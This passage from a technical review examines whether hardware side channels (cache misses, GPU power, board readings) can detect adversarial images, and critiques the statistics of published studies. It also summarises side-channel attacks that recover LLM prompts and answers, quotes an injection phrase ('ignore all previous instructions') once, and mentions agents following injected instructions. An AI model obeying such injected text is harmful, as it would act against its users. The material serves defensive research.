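- Expert routing: mixture-of-experts models read different weights for different tokens. Sun and Xiao exclude these models from their proofs for this reason.
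- Early exits: some networks can stop at an intermediate layer once they are confident, so a difficult input runs through more layers.
- Variable length: longer prompts and answers take more work. *Shape and Substance* (2026) reports that image preprocessing can have the same effect in models that handle both pictures and text, with measurable differences in running time and cache activity.

An attacker who slightly alters a fixed-size photograph may trigger none of these larger exceptions. For instance, if the amount of preprocessing depends on an image's dimensions, changing its pixels doesn't affect it. A detector for an ordinary image classifier therefore has to rely mostly on branches, zeros, unusual floating-point values and power.

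### Two ways an attack could show

The perturbation may itself cause unusual hardware activity. A picture of a handwritten digit is mostly black background, with pixel values of exactly zero. FGSM with an ε of 0.25 turns many of those zeros into 0.25, so a chip that skips zeros does more computation. This signal could be strong, but it depends on the blank background, and a photograph of a street has few pixels that are exactly zero. Harmless noise of the same strength would also have much the same effect.

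Alternatively, the activity may resemble the true class while the model outputs a different one. Early layers of an image classifier respond to features such as edges and textures, and a picture of a dog altered slightly to make the model output "cat" still has mostly a dog's edges and textures. The activity only has to shift towards "cat" near the end of the network. If much of the hardware trace comes from layers where the activity still resembles a dog's, the trace won't match the model's label.

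This explanation holds only if different classes leave different traces. *How Secure are Deep Learning Algorithms from Side-Channel based Reverse Engineering?* found that the average number of cache misses varied between categories of images. The paper speculates that each class activates some neurons that other classes leave inactive. But a real difference between averages can still be too small to classify a single image.

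Class differences also explain why several detectors keep one template per predicted class. Suppose that normal pictures of cats cause 100,000 cache misses on average and pictures of dogs cause 104,000, each with a standard deviation of 1,000. An attacker alters a picture of a dog so that the model labels it "cat", and the processor records 103,800 misses. Among all normal pictures, half of them cats and half dogs, the average is 102,000 and the standard deviation is about 2,240, so this count is 0.8 standard deviations above average. It is 3.8 standard deviations above the average in the cat template. AdvHunter uses per-class templates with CPU counters, AdvScan with power measurements, and EMShepherd with electromagnetic emissions.

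By the same reasoning, such a detector should struggle to notice an attack that swaps one breed of dog for another, since the two may leave almost identical traces. Untargeted attacks such as DeepFool push an input across the nearest decision boundary, which will often lead to a similar class. For a model with 1,000 classes, the detector also needs 1,000 templates, each based on enough normal examples to estimate its spread. A language model has no small set of classes to build templates for, since at each step it selects from tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

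A detector may respond to the perturbation itself or to a mismatch between the image and its predicted label, and experimenters can test which. Random noise that is as strong as the attack but leaves the label unchanged should raise alarms only if the detector responds to the perturbation. Clean images that the model misclassifies should raise alarms only if the detector responds to the mismatch. An operator might want to catch those misclassifications, but they count as false alarms if the detector is meant to recognise attacks. A study that compares only clean, correctly classified images with successful attacks can't separate the two explanations, because successful attacks involve both a perturbation and a mismatch.

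### What eavesdroppers have recovered

Security researchers have studied what an attacker could learn from hardware traces. Their results are good evidence that these traces can reveal an input's content, at least when a language model looks up tokens on the CPU.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, ran five open models on a desktop PC while another program, without special privileges, monitored the processor's cache. They reconstructed text from which rows of the embedding table the model used and when. The average character-level similarity to the original was 94.8% for answers and 82.7% for prompts. Answers are easier to reconstruct because a model generates one token at a time, which reveals the order of the tokens. It processes a prompt's tokens together, so the trace shows which words were present but not their order. For prompts averaging 180 to 209 tokens, the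 similarity was only 32–34%.

The team also used fine-tuned language models to put the words in order and fill gaps, and these models supplied part of the result. When one model had only the reconstructed answer, its guess at the prompt reached 55.2% similarity, compared with 76.2% when it also had the prompt's trace. The trace added information, but an answer alone often reveals much of the prompt.

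The attack required the embedding lookup to run on the CPU and the spy program to share the memory that held the embedding table. It worked on all ten frameworks that the team tested on a CPU, and on nine of them when the model also used a GPU. The exception, Hugging Face Transformers, did the lookup on the GPU, so the spy program couldn't detect it through the CPU's cache.

How much a spy recovers also depends on the kind of text. In *Spill The Beans* by Adiletta and Sunar (2025), a single observation recovered 80–90% of a secret API key, but at most 40% of ordinary English. Keys draw on a small set of tokens, so the spy had fewer table rows to monitor. Monitoring more rows covers more of the vocabulary, but the evidence is then more likely to disappear from the cache before the spy can check it. This attack, too, required the table to be in memory that the spy's program could share.

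In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) removed the need for shared model data by studying a different lookup. Software on the CPU uses this lookup to convert each number a language model outputs into a piece of text. The team reconstructed answers from the cache activity of this step on a laptop and a desktop, with two models and two widely used software libraries. Another language model judged whether each reconstruction had the same meaning as the original. For full answers to general questions, the success rate ranged from 57% to 87%, and answers from the model with the larger vocabulary were consistently harder to reconstruct.

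The judge sometimes accepted inaccurate reconstructions. In one, a sentence about the symptoms of fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome had become one about cyanobacteria and fungi. The spy program also had to run on the same physical core as the model's software and learn that particular process's memory patterns beforehand. The success rate for the opening part of an answer fell from 62% in the controlled desktop test to 30% when the team attacked OpenClaw, an AI agent, during live use.

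Encrypting a virtual machine's memory doesn't prevent this kind of leak. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) considered a malicious cloud operator whose customer runs a language model in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. The operator can't read the machine's memory, but can observe which parts of the tokenizer's vocabulary table the software uses when it splits a prompt into tokens. Hornetz and colleagues exactly recovered 287 of 500 short questions with one model and 316 with another, using one trace per prompt. They assumed the operator had already located the table, which took about six hours in their tests.

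A shared prompt cache leaks whether a new prompt begins with text already in the cache, because the first token of the answer then arrives sooner. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared response times in September and October 2024 for new prompts and for prompts whose opening had already been sent. The team detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, and at 7 of these one user's prompt could speed up the response to another's. At least five providers made changes after the team reported its findings.

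Timing can reveal a lot where accounts still share a cache. In Sun and Xiao's tests on a single server with realistic traffic at up to half its capacity, one attempt could detect whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache, with a true-positive rate at least 98 percentage points above the false-positive rate. The attacker needed an exact candidate text, a cache shared between accounts and a brief gap in other users' requests. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that the risk also varies with the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load and the hardware.

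Most providers now separate caches by account or organization. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) investigates whether gateways undo this protection when they send many customers' requests through one set of credentials. The timing shows only whether someone recently sent the same text, so a prompt containing an attack would produce the same speed-up as one containing a recipe.

### From content to intent

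These results fall far short of a detector of malicious prompts. Most of the studies of token lookups tracked *which* memory locations the software used, whereas an ordinary performance counter records only *how many* events occurred. For any sentence of 20 different tokens, the model reads 20 rows of the embedding table. The row addresses depend on the tokens but the count does not, so a counter total discards most of the information that allowed attackers to reconstruct text.

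Recovering every token would still not show whether a prompt was malicious. The sentence "ignore all previous instructions" uses the same tokens and table rows whether it is an example in a security course or an attack hidden in a web page that an AI agent is reading.

Even a rough reconstruction of the input is useful to a spy, but a defender who operates the model usually has the text already. A hardware record might still show the defender how the system responds to the text, such as through unusual expert routing, a very long answer or an unexpected program launch.

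### The privacy cost of stored traces

A trace detailed enough to expose a suspicious prompt can also expose an ordinary one. When Hornetz and colleagues gave their test system 500 fictitious customer profiles, the traces revealed the complete credit card details in 79.2% of cases with one model and 93.6% with the other. An operator who stored such traces for security would in effect be keeping a second copy of users' data. If the operator deleted prompts after 30 days but kept traces for a year, a thief or an investigator might still recover the prompts.

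Counter totals reveal much less, but *TranScope*'s results suggest they could help someone infer whether a person's record was in a model's training data. Access to the counters also needs to be controlled. *Shape and Substance* notes that default Linux settings let unprivileged programs read them. A company that relaxes restrictions further to run a detector may also help an attacker on the same machine.

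The safest design calculates the detector's score immediately and discards the trace, but then nobody can investigate an alarm in detail or retrain the detector on past data. Keeping only totals is a compromise, though it loses the order and location of events, which may be what distinguishes an attack.

Privacy fixes can also remove the signal a detector uses. Intel's security announcement *TDXRay* (2026), a response to the TDX study, attributes the leak to memory accesses that depend on secret data and advises developers to prevent it in software. Hornetz and colleagues built a vocabulary table whose lookups all produce the same pattern of memory accesses, with a slowdown they consider acceptable. A detector trained on the old lookup patterns would stop working once the operator installed such a table.

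## Experiments with CPU performance counters

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether CPU performance counters can reveal adversarial examples. In *Can Hardware Performance Counters Detect Adversarial Inputs?*, Derasari, Koppineedi and Venkataramani (2020) altered inputs with FGSM at an ε of 0.01 and found no robust pattern that distinguished them from normal ones. Some counters changed by about 1%, but the changes were inconsistent and not statistically meaningful. *AdvHunter* (Alam and Maniatakos, 2024) presents a detector that reached 99.25% accuracy using cache-miss counts.

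These figures come from Bouhlal and Brust's summary of both studies, which doesn't give the datasets, networks or processors, or how often each team measured an input. Any explanation of the disagreement is therefore partly guesswork. The summary gives AdvHunter's accuracy as "up to" 99.25%, so this is its best result rather than a typical one. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and altered images, that accuracy means 7.5 mistakes per 1,000 decisions. If all of them were false alarms, the false-positive rate would be 1.5%.

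Derasari and colleagues' 1% is how much a counter changed, while AdvHunter's 99.25% is how often a detector was right, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. How easy a change is to detect depends on its size relative to how much counts vary across normal inputs. Even a small change can be easy to detect if normal inputs all produce nearly the same count.

### From counts to a decision

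Like AdvScan, AdvHunter is meant for a defender who can see a proprietary model's output label but not its internals. However, the defender needs control of the machine. Alam's earlier study, *How Secure are Deep Learning Algorithms from Side-Channel based Reverse Engineering?*, used perf with administrator privileges to monitor the model's process, which a customer who sends pictures to someone else's server could not do.

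The detector reads hardware counters during inference and uses Gaussian mixture models to decide whether the counts look normal. A Gaussian mixture is a sum of several bell curves. For a single event, such as cache misses, it gives a count x the probability density

$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)$$

where K is the number of bell curves, μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of curve k, and πₖ is the share of normal inputs that belong to it. The shares add up to 1.

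To build such a detector, the defender first runs normal inputs through the model and groups the counts by predicted class. The defender then fits a mixture to each group by finding the means, standard deviations and shares that make the recorded counts most probable. Next, the defender scores each normal input, usually with −ln p(x), which is high when the count is improbable. A threshold that 99% of normal inputs stay below gives a false-positive rate of about 1%. When a new input arrives, the defender reads the count and the predicted label, calculates the score under that label's mixture, and raises an alarm if it is above the threshold. The defender can also run each input several times and use the average count, as long as the normal inputs were measured the same way.

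A mixture can catch inputs that a single bell curve would miss. Suppose 60% of the normal pictures labelled "cat" cause about 100,000 cache misses and the other 40%, perhaps close-ups, cause about 104,000, with a standard deviation of 500 in each group. A new picture labelled "cat" causes 102,000. A single bell curve fitted to all the cats has a mean of 101,600 and a standard deviation of about 2,020, so the new picture looks ordinary. Under the mixture, it is four standard deviations from both groups, and the detector flags it because its score of 15.1 exceeds the threshold of about 11.2 for a 1% false-positive rate. A picture with 101,000 misses scores 9.6 and passes.

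With few normal examples per class, a mixture with many curves can fit random variation in the sample and then flag ordinary inputs that fall between the curves. The defender therefore needs to set the threshold on normal inputs that were not used to fit the mixture.

The choice of event can also affect the score, which will be somewhat too high if a team tries several events and publishes the best. But selection alone could not produce a figure like 99.25%. If ten events were all useless and the team tested each on 200 inputs, their accuracies would vary around 50% with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the best of the ten would average roughly 55%. So if the 99.25% is correct, the measurements did differ between the clean and altered inputs, though the attack may not have caused the difference.

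### Why cache misses rather than branches

Alam's earlier study with Mukhopadhyay helps explain why cache misses might be the most useful event. The study concerned privacy and included no attacks on the model. The researchers ran two small TensorFlow image classifiers on an Intel Xeon E5-2690 processor, one for handwritten digits from MNIST and the other for small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. For four categories in each dataset, they compared every pair of categories with a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain.

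The number of cache misses differed at the 5% significance level for all 12 pairs, but the number of branches did so for only three. Twelve comparisons at that level would produce 0.6 false positives on average by chance, and none of the three branch results would survive a standard correction for running 12 tests. The branch results fit the argument that a network executes nearly the same number of branches whatever image it receives.

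A t-value grows with the number of images, so it can be very large even when the two groups overlap heavily. MNIST has about 1,000 test images per digit, and the study used all of them for the categories it compared. With these sample sizes, the t-values can be converted into approximate gaps between group means, measured in standard deviations, and then into AUCs if the counts follow normal distributions with equal variance.

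| Pairs of digit categories | Size of t-value for cache misses | Gap in standard deviations | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most different pair | 40.5 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| Next four pairs | 21.0 to 25.8 | 0.9 to 1.2 | 0.75 to 0.79 |
| Least different pair | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.53 |

The cache-miss count therefore carries information about the category, but not enough to classify a single picture reliably. It is nearly useless for telling apart the two categories whose counts differ least, even though the t-test found a significant difference between them (p = 0.011).

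Some of the gap might also come from slow changes in the machine's state. The paper describes monitoring each category individually and doesn't mention mixing the order. If the researchers ran all the pictures of one digit before starting the next, such a change would look like a difference between digits.

When clean and altered inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector needs a gap of about 4.9 standard deviations between their means to be right 99.25% of the time. The most different pair of digits in the table had a gap of 1.8, which would allow an accuracy of about 82%. If AdvHunter relies on the mismatch between an image and its predicted label, then either its classes differed much more than these digits did, or its measurements were much less noisy. A larger network on more varied pictures could produce bigger differences between classes, and averaging repeated runs could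 reduce the noise.

### What averaging can and cannot do

Counts vary between runs of the same picture and between different pictures of the same class. Averaging repeated runs of one picture reduces only the variation between runs.

Let Δ be the average shift that an attack causes, σ_run the standard deviation between runs of one input, and σ_input the standard deviation between normal inputs once the run-to-run noise is gone. With bell-shaped variation and n independent runs per input, the AUC is

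$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\left(\sigma_{\text{input}}^2+\sigma_{\text{run}}^2/n\right)}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-shaped variable falls below z.

With a 1% shift, as in Derasari and colleagues' result, and an illustrative total spread of 2% for a single measurement, one run per input gives an AUC of 0.64. The effect of averaging depends on how much of that spread is between runs and how much is between inputs. In the middle column of the table, the spread is 1.6% between runs and 1.2% between inputs, which combine to 2% because their squares add.

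| Runs averaged per input | All spread is between runs | Mixed | All spread is between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

If all the noise is between runs of the same input, averaging 25 runs turns a poor detector into a good one, and averaging about 95 would bring its accuracy to 99.25%. Repetition doesn't help if all the noise is between inputs. In the mixed case, most of the improvement comes from the first few runs, and the AUC cannot rise much above 0.72. Two teams could therefore publish very different scores for the same attack, model and processor if one measured each input once and the other averaged many runs.

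An experimenter can find out which column applies by running, say, 100 normal images 25 times each. The variation within each image's 25 counts gives σ_run, and the variation between the 100 averages gives σ_input after subtracting the small run-to-run noise left in them. Any study that averages repeated runs should publish both numbers, because readers otherwise can't tell how the detector would perform on a single run.

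Comparing each altered image with its clean original can make detection look easier than it is. If every altered image causes exactly 1% more cache misses than its original, and the clean images themselves vary by 2%, the paired comparison will show a perfectly consistent effect. A deployed detector has no original to compare with, so its AUC is only 0.64.

Paul and Zuzak ran into the noise problem with power measurements. A single recording for a clean picture looked almost the same as one for an altered picture with the same predicted label. When they averaged 150 recordings from different clean inputs and 150 from different altered ones, a visible gap appeared between the two averages. Because each recording came from a different input, averaging removed differences between inputs as well as measurement noise. The gap therefore shows that the groups differ, but a detector has to judge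 one input at a time. Paul and Zuzak also point out that an attacker usually submits an altered input only once. An operator who keeps the input can run it again, which takes extra computation, but this isn't possible with a monitor that only measures the device from outside.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Repetition is one possible explanation. Another, which may be more important, is how the teams compared the counts. In the earlier example, normal cats averaged 100,000 cache misses, normal dogs averaged 104,000, and an altered dog that the model labelled "cat" caused 103,800. Suppose that this count is typical of altered dogs, and that altered cats labelled "dog" average 100,200.

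The average altered picture has a count 3.8 standard deviations from the template for its predicted label. Comparing counts before and after the attack in the same data can make the counter seem to vary only slightly and inconsistently, because the counts change by 0.2%, downwards for dogs and upwards for cats. The average change over equal numbers of each is exactly zero.

If Derasari and colleagues looked for a general shift between clean and altered inputs, that could explain much of the disagreement. But this explanation may not hold when the gap between classes is smaller. It works in this example because the gap between cats and dogs is four standard deviations, more than twice the largest gap between digits in Alam's earlier study.

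Attack strength probably matters as well. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 changes each pixel by at most about 2.5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image. Paul and Zuzak tested FGSM at values from 0.01 to 0.1, so Derasari and colleagues' setting is at the weak end of that range. If a counter's response were proportional to ε, a shift of 1% at 0.01 would become 5% at 0.05. With a spread of 2%, the AUC would then rise from 0.64 to 0.96 without repeating the measurements. The response may not be proportional, but a test at one small ε can't rule out a signal at larger ones.

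A weak attack may also fail to change the label. If the model still classifies an altered image correctly, there is no mismatch, and a per-class detector is unlikely to flag the image. If an attack succeeds on 40% of images, and a detector has an AUC of 0.95 on those and 0.5 on the rest, its AUC on the whole set is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68. A study that discards failed attacks would report 0.95 for the same detector. Discarding them is reasonable if the aim is to detect inputs that fool the model, but the paper has to disclose it.

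The choice between targeted and untargeted attacks has a similar effect. Basic FGSM has no target and often moves the input to a class similar to the original, whereas in a targeted attack the experimenter can choose a class whose normal counts differ greatly from the original's. In the digit study, the same counter on the same network would give an AUC of about 0.90 for one pair of classes and 0.53 for another, and an average over all targets could hide both extremes.

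A different processor or software library could alone change the result. Cache misses depend on how much of the model fits in the cache, and libraries differ in how they divide up a matrix multiplication. A processor whose cache holds all the weights may record few misses during inference, and other programs may cause many of those. With a smaller cache, the processor has to fetch weights from memory on every run, which causes many more misses, but most of them will be the same for every input.

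Recording too many events at once can obscure small shifts in the counts. Alam and Mukhopadhyay note that some processors offer more than 1,000 events and that perf can usually observe only six to eight at once. If a study requested more, perf would count each event for only part of the run and scale up the result. The resulting errors could easily exceed 1%, so a real shift of 1% would look inconsistent from one counter to the next.

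Unrelated work could hide a shift in the counts. If a monitor counts events from the moment the program starts, the total includes loading the library, the model and the image. Suppose that loading these causes 19 million cache misses and the inference causes 1 million. An attack that changes the inference's misses by 10% then changes the total by only 0.5%. Counting only during the forward pass would avoid this.

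Some mistakes would instead make a detector look better than it is. An altered image often makes a larger file than the original, because fine noise compresses badly, and larger files take more work to decode. If the count includes decoding, the detector may be responding to the file rather than to the network's activity. If researchers measure all the clean images before the altered ones, the detector may learn to recognise a warmer machine or a fuller cache. Either mistake could produce a near-perfect score without any signal from the model. There is no evidence of either mistake in AdvHunter, but a replication would need to rule them out.

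### An experiment that could settle it

No independent team appears to have repeated either study. Bouhlal and Brust noticed that published hardware results conflict. Their own result was at chance level, but it came from board-level readings instead of CPU counters, so it doesn't show which of the earlier teams was right.

A useful replication would start with Derasari and colleagues' attack, FGSM at ε = 0.01, and analyse the same recordings twice, once for a general shift and once against per-class templates. If only the template analysis produced a high AUC, the choice of analysis would explain most of the conflict. The team could then raise ε in steps and report the AUC for one run and for 25 runs at each step. Random noise of the same strength as the attack and clean but misclassified images would serve as controls.

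These experiments could run on one machine with a small neural network. Repeating them on a second processor and with a second library would take little extra work and would show whether the result depends on either. The recordings should mix clean and altered images in random order, and every image should reach the model in the same file format.

Until someone does this, the results from AdvHunter and from Derasari and colleagues are reasonable evidence that cache misses can reveal some attacks on some systems, but that the signal isn't obvious with a weak attack. An operator with a different processor can't predict much from either result.

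### No experiments with scheduler traces

No published experiment appears to use context switches, run-queue delays or other scheduler events to distinguish anomalous inputs from normal ones. The detection studies that Bouhlal and Brust review instead use CPU counters, GPU readings, image statistics and measurements of the model's layers.

This gap leaves the question open, but detection looks difficult for an ordinary image classifier. If a forward pass causes 40 context switches on average, and these occur independently and at random, the standard deviation would be about 6.3. An attack that added one switch would then give an AUC of only 0.54, and an attack would have to add about 15 switches to reach 0.95.

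This would be easy to test because the Linux kernel counts context switches in software, so perf can record them without using any of the processor's few hardware counters. A team repeating the AdvHunter experiment could record them in every run, separating voluntary from involuntary switches where possible and keeping the thread pool's settings fixed.

Scheduler events are more likely to help detect an anomalous input when it causes extra work or starts new programs, such as when an AI agent follows an injected instruction to run a command. But when a new program starts, its process is the evidence, and an operator can record the launch directly instead of inferring it from thread timing.

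## Experiments with GPU and board monitoring tools

The monitoring tools supplied with a GPU or an embedded board are easy to deploy, because nobody has to choose processor events or change the model's code. Two teams have tested whether these tools' readings reveal altered images. Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2021), in *Detect Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks With GPU Monitoring*, reported accuracies above 90% for some attacks. Bouhlal and Brust, at the German Aerospace Center, did no better than chance. However, Zoppi and Ceccarelli's detector judged short periods in which the GPU processed many images of the same kind, while Bouhlal and Brust's judged one image at a time.

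### A stream of images on a desktop GPU

Zoppi and Ceccarelli hypothesized that an altered image activates different neurons and so changes the load on the GPU. They ran image classifiers on an NVIDIA Quadro RTX 5000 and logged every indicator that nvidia-smi offers for it. They sampled the main set of indicators about every 30 milliseconds. Many indicators never changed, and they kept only 12. They also discarded the timestamps, because a detector could otherwise learn when each attack took place.

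The images came from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a set of 96 × 96 colour photographs. For each dataset, the team trained four networks and attacked them with up to 14 methods, including DeepFool, PGD and two versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. All-black and all-white images served as extreme cases. The team collected roughly 800,000 rows for each network, half of them while the GPU processed normal images. The detector was a neural network trained on labelled rows of both kinds, so its training data included examples of every attack in its test.

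| Task | MNIST | CIFAR-10 and STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect all attacks together | Above 70% on all four networks, 81% at best | Clearly lower; 67% and 65% on two CIFAR-10 networks |
| Detect one known attack | Above 80% in most cases, with peaks above 90% | Lower in general, but above 90% for one Carlini-Wagner attack on three CIFAR-10 networks |

Accuracy was below 60% for the worst combinations of attack, network and dataset. On MNIST, it was highest for DeepFool and NewtonFool, which use gradients, and for HopSkipJump and SimBA, which need only the model's outputs.

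Bouhlal and Brust summarise these results as 80–90% for attacks such as DeepFool and SimBA on MNIST, falling to 65–70% on CIFAR and STL. Both ranges are roughly right, but they seem to come from different tasks. The MNIST figures are for single attacks, while the 65–70% range resembles the scores for all attacks together. MNIST networks scored between 70% and 81% on that harder task, so the gap between datasets is smaller than it appears in their summary. They also omit the Carlini-Wagner result on CIFAR-10, one of the strongest in the study.

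Zoppi and Ceccarelli think detection was harder on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 because the networks for those datasets have more weights and extract more features. The images may also matter, because faint noise replaces many of the zeros in an MNIST picture's black background, which could change how much power the chip draws. Power draw was the most informative of the 12 indicators, although none was very informative alone.

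In an earlier study of self-driving models, Deng and colleagues reported spikes in GPU memory use and utilization during attacks. Zoppi and Ceccarelli found no such spikes, and memory use stayed constant while a network ran. They suspect that Deng's team was running defensive software at the same time, which may have caused the spikes.

The team also measured detection accuracy on all the images that each attack produced and on only those that fooled the network, duplicating the latter to make the sets equally large. Accuracy was nearly the same on both, usually within 10 percentage points for any one attack. Because a failed attack usually leaves the predicted label unchanged, the detector was probably responding to the perturbation or to something about the recording, rather than to a mismatch between the image and its label. The study did not test random noise of the same strength, so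 it can't show whether harmless changes would also have set off the detector.

Even the detector with the best result for all attacks combined would be hard to use as an alarm. If its 81% accuracy were the same for normal and altered images, it would raise about six false alarms a second on a GPU processing only normal images.

### One image at a time on a Jetson board

Bouhlal and Brust presented their study at the German aerospace congress in 2025 and published it in 2026. They ran a network that marks ships in satellite photographs on a Jetson AGX Orin, a board for drones and other vehicles. The network estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a ship. Its intersection over union on validation images was 0.90, meaning that the overlap between the marked area and the true ship area was 90% of their combined area.

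The team created ten sets of 10,000 altered images. One used FGSM with an ε of 0.02 and another used PGD with an ε of 0.1. The other eight used blur, random noise, salt-and-pepper noise or colour inversion, each at two strengths. For every set, the team combined the altered images with 10,000 clean ones, trained a classifier on 70% of the total and tested it on the remaining 6,000.

It did this separately with three kinds of data. Tegrastats logged the board readings every 10 milliseconds. The paper's "profiling data" combined statistics of the network's output with the running times of its operations. The image statistics included brightness, texture and frequency content.

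| Alteration | AUC, board readings | AUC, profiling data | Errors in 6,000, image statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.493 | 0.710 | 20 |
| PGD | 0.489 | 0.889 | 7 |
| Blur, weaker | 0.500 | 0.530 | 7 |
| Blur, stronger | 0.484 | 0.568 | 3 |
| Random noise, weaker | 0.507 | 0.530 | 7 |
| Random noise, stronger | 0.492 | 0.654 | 1 |
| Salt-and-pepper, light | 0.490 | 0.587 | 15 |
| Salt-and-pepper, heavy | 0.501 | 0.891 | 0 |
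| Colour inversion, partial | 0.487 | 0.521 | 16 |
| Colour inversion, full | 0.491 | 0.528 | 46 |

The image statistics had an AUC of 1.000, to three decimal places, for every alteration. The board readings were useless for all ten.

The FGSM result shows how much signal the board readings could still have contained. The classifier correctly flagged 1,430 altered images and passed 1,542 clean ones, but it also flagged 1,458 clean images and missed 1,570 altered ones. Its accuracy was therefore

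$$\hat p=\frac{1430+1542}{6000}=0.495$$

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the usual 95% confidence interval for a mean. Accuracy is the mean of 6,000 ones and zeros, so the interval is

$$0.495\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.495\times0.505}{6000}}=0.495\pm0.013$$

or 48.3% to 50.8%. At the upper end, the classifier would flag altered images only 1.6 percentage points more often than clean ones. If its scores for the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, their means would be 0.04 standard deviations apart, for an AUC of about 0.51. The result rules out any larger effect that this classifier could have extracted from these readings, which means it rules out anything useful for judging a single image.

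The interval treats the 6,000 images as independent and accounts only for variation from the choice of images, not for differences between boards or networks. A different classifier might also find a pattern that this one missed, although consistent failure on ten kinds of alteration makes that less likely.

### Recording order

The order in which images are run can make a detector seem perfect even if it cannot detect attacks. Suppose every inference leaves 0.1 MB in a cache. If 10,000 clean images run first and 10,000 altered ones follow, every altered image has a higher memory reading than every clean one. A detector that uses only memory readings then gets an AUC of 1.0, even if the attack has no effect on the hardware. If clean and altered images alternate, memory still grows by 2,000 MB over the whole run, but each altered image's reading is only 0.1 MB higher than that of the clean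 image before it, so the same detector's AUC is almost exactly 0.5.

Bouhlal and Brust avoided this with round-robin recording, in which each round takes the next clean image and the next image from each altered set. The recording order is especially important because a full experiment could last several days.

Round-robin recording still runs the versions in a fixed order within each round. If the clean version always runs first, it might be the only one that runs while the previous photograph's data is still in the cache. Krishnamachari therefore recommends randomizing the order within each group of related runs, and *Duet Benchmarking* (2020) describes randomized interleaving as the best current practice for comparing workloads. A fixed order could have produced a false signal in this experiment, but the chance-level scores suggest that it didn't.

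Zoppi and Ceccarelli also controlled for recording order. They noticed that the GPU warmed up from about 30 °C to more than 60 °C during a run, so a detector could separate normal images from attacks by temperature if the normal images all came first. They therefore alternated 15 seconds of normal images with 15 seconds of one attack, paused for about 2 seconds between blocks and repeated the cycle 25 to 30 times. They also discarded the first and last 50 of the roughly 500 rows in each block. A steady drift in temperature or memory is therefore unlikely to explain their results.

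### Neighbouring readings in training and test data

The way Zoppi and Ceccarelli divided their data creates a less obvious problem. They shuffled all the rows before using 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. Each block contributed about 400 rows, so a typical test row from an attack had about 200 others from the same 15 seconds in the training data. If the GPU's temperature or power level was slightly unusual during that block, the detector could use it to match the test row to the block and assign the block's label.

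The same mistake has misled researchers who study brain signals. In one well-known experiment, people looked at photographs from 40 classes while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity, and a classifier identified the class from the recordings with 82.9% accuracy. The experimenters had shown all 50 photographs of each class in a row, then divided each block between training and test data. In *Training on the test set?*, Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the recordings with whole blocks held out for testing, and accuracy fell to chance. Accuracy was also at chance on new recordings for which they showed the classes in random order.

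In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put electrode caps on ten watermelons, which have no brain activity, and recorded each for over an hour. They labelled the recordings as if the watermelons had taken part in three standard experiments. A simple network predicted the labels with 83–89% accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance in the two experiments where the team could hold out whole blocks.

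Zoppi and Ceccarelli's power readings make this kind of leak more likely. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) found that GPUs of NVIDIA's Turing generation, which includes the Quadro RTX 5000, update their power reading every 100 milliseconds and report the average over that time. With a new row every 30 milliseconds, about three consecutive rows share the same power value. If half the rows are randomly assigned to training, a test row has a 75% chance of having at least one of the other two in the training set. Newer hardware may not help much, because *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that NVIDIA GPUs still provide new power values only about ten times a second.

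The leak probably doesn't explain all of the detector's accuracy. It affected every attack in the study, yet accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90%, and the all-black and all-white images were usually among the easiest to detect. This suggests that the readings contained some information about the images. The simplest check would be to retrain the detector with whole blocks held out. The team published its code and about 10 GB of GPU logs, so others could do this without repeating the experiment if the logs still show which rows came from the same block.

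In Bouhlal and Brust's experiment, neighbouring recordings could have had the opposite effect. Round-robin recording captures a clean image and its altered versions one after another, so their board readings should be very similar, but their labels differ. If the clean version was in the training data and an altered one in the test data, a classifier that had memorized the readings would tend to give the wrong answer. This might be why seven of the ten AUCs for board readings are slightly below 0.5, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Keeping all versions of a photograph together in either the training or the test data would avoid the problem.

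### Many images in one reading

The two studies could both be right even if Zoppi and Ceccarelli's scores hold up under a stricter split of the data. Their GPU processed small images so quickly that each reading covered many images, either all normal or all altered. Averaging over many altered images can reveal an effect that is too small to detect in any one of them.

Suppose an attack shifts a reading by 0.04 standard deviations per image, about the largest shift consistent with Bouhlal and Brust's FGSM result. A detector that judges single images would be right 50.8% of the time. A GPU that classifies 6,000 small images a second processes 600 of them during one 100-millisecond power reading. If the noise is independent from image to image, the shift in the average over those 600 images is about one standard deviation of that average, and accuracy would rise to 69%. The gain would be smaller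 in practice because some noise, such as that from temperature, affects all 600 images together and doesn't average out.

This advantage disappears when attacks are rare. Zoppi and Ceccarelli acknowledge that their system could not detect a few altered images scattered among normal ones. They suggest using it where an attack lasts for many frames, such as when a car's camera repeatedly sees a traffic sign with an adversarial sticker. They also expect it to work better with larger images, which a typical GPU processes at 10 to 30 per second. At 30 per second, each power reading would still be an average over three images.

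### What the profiling data contained

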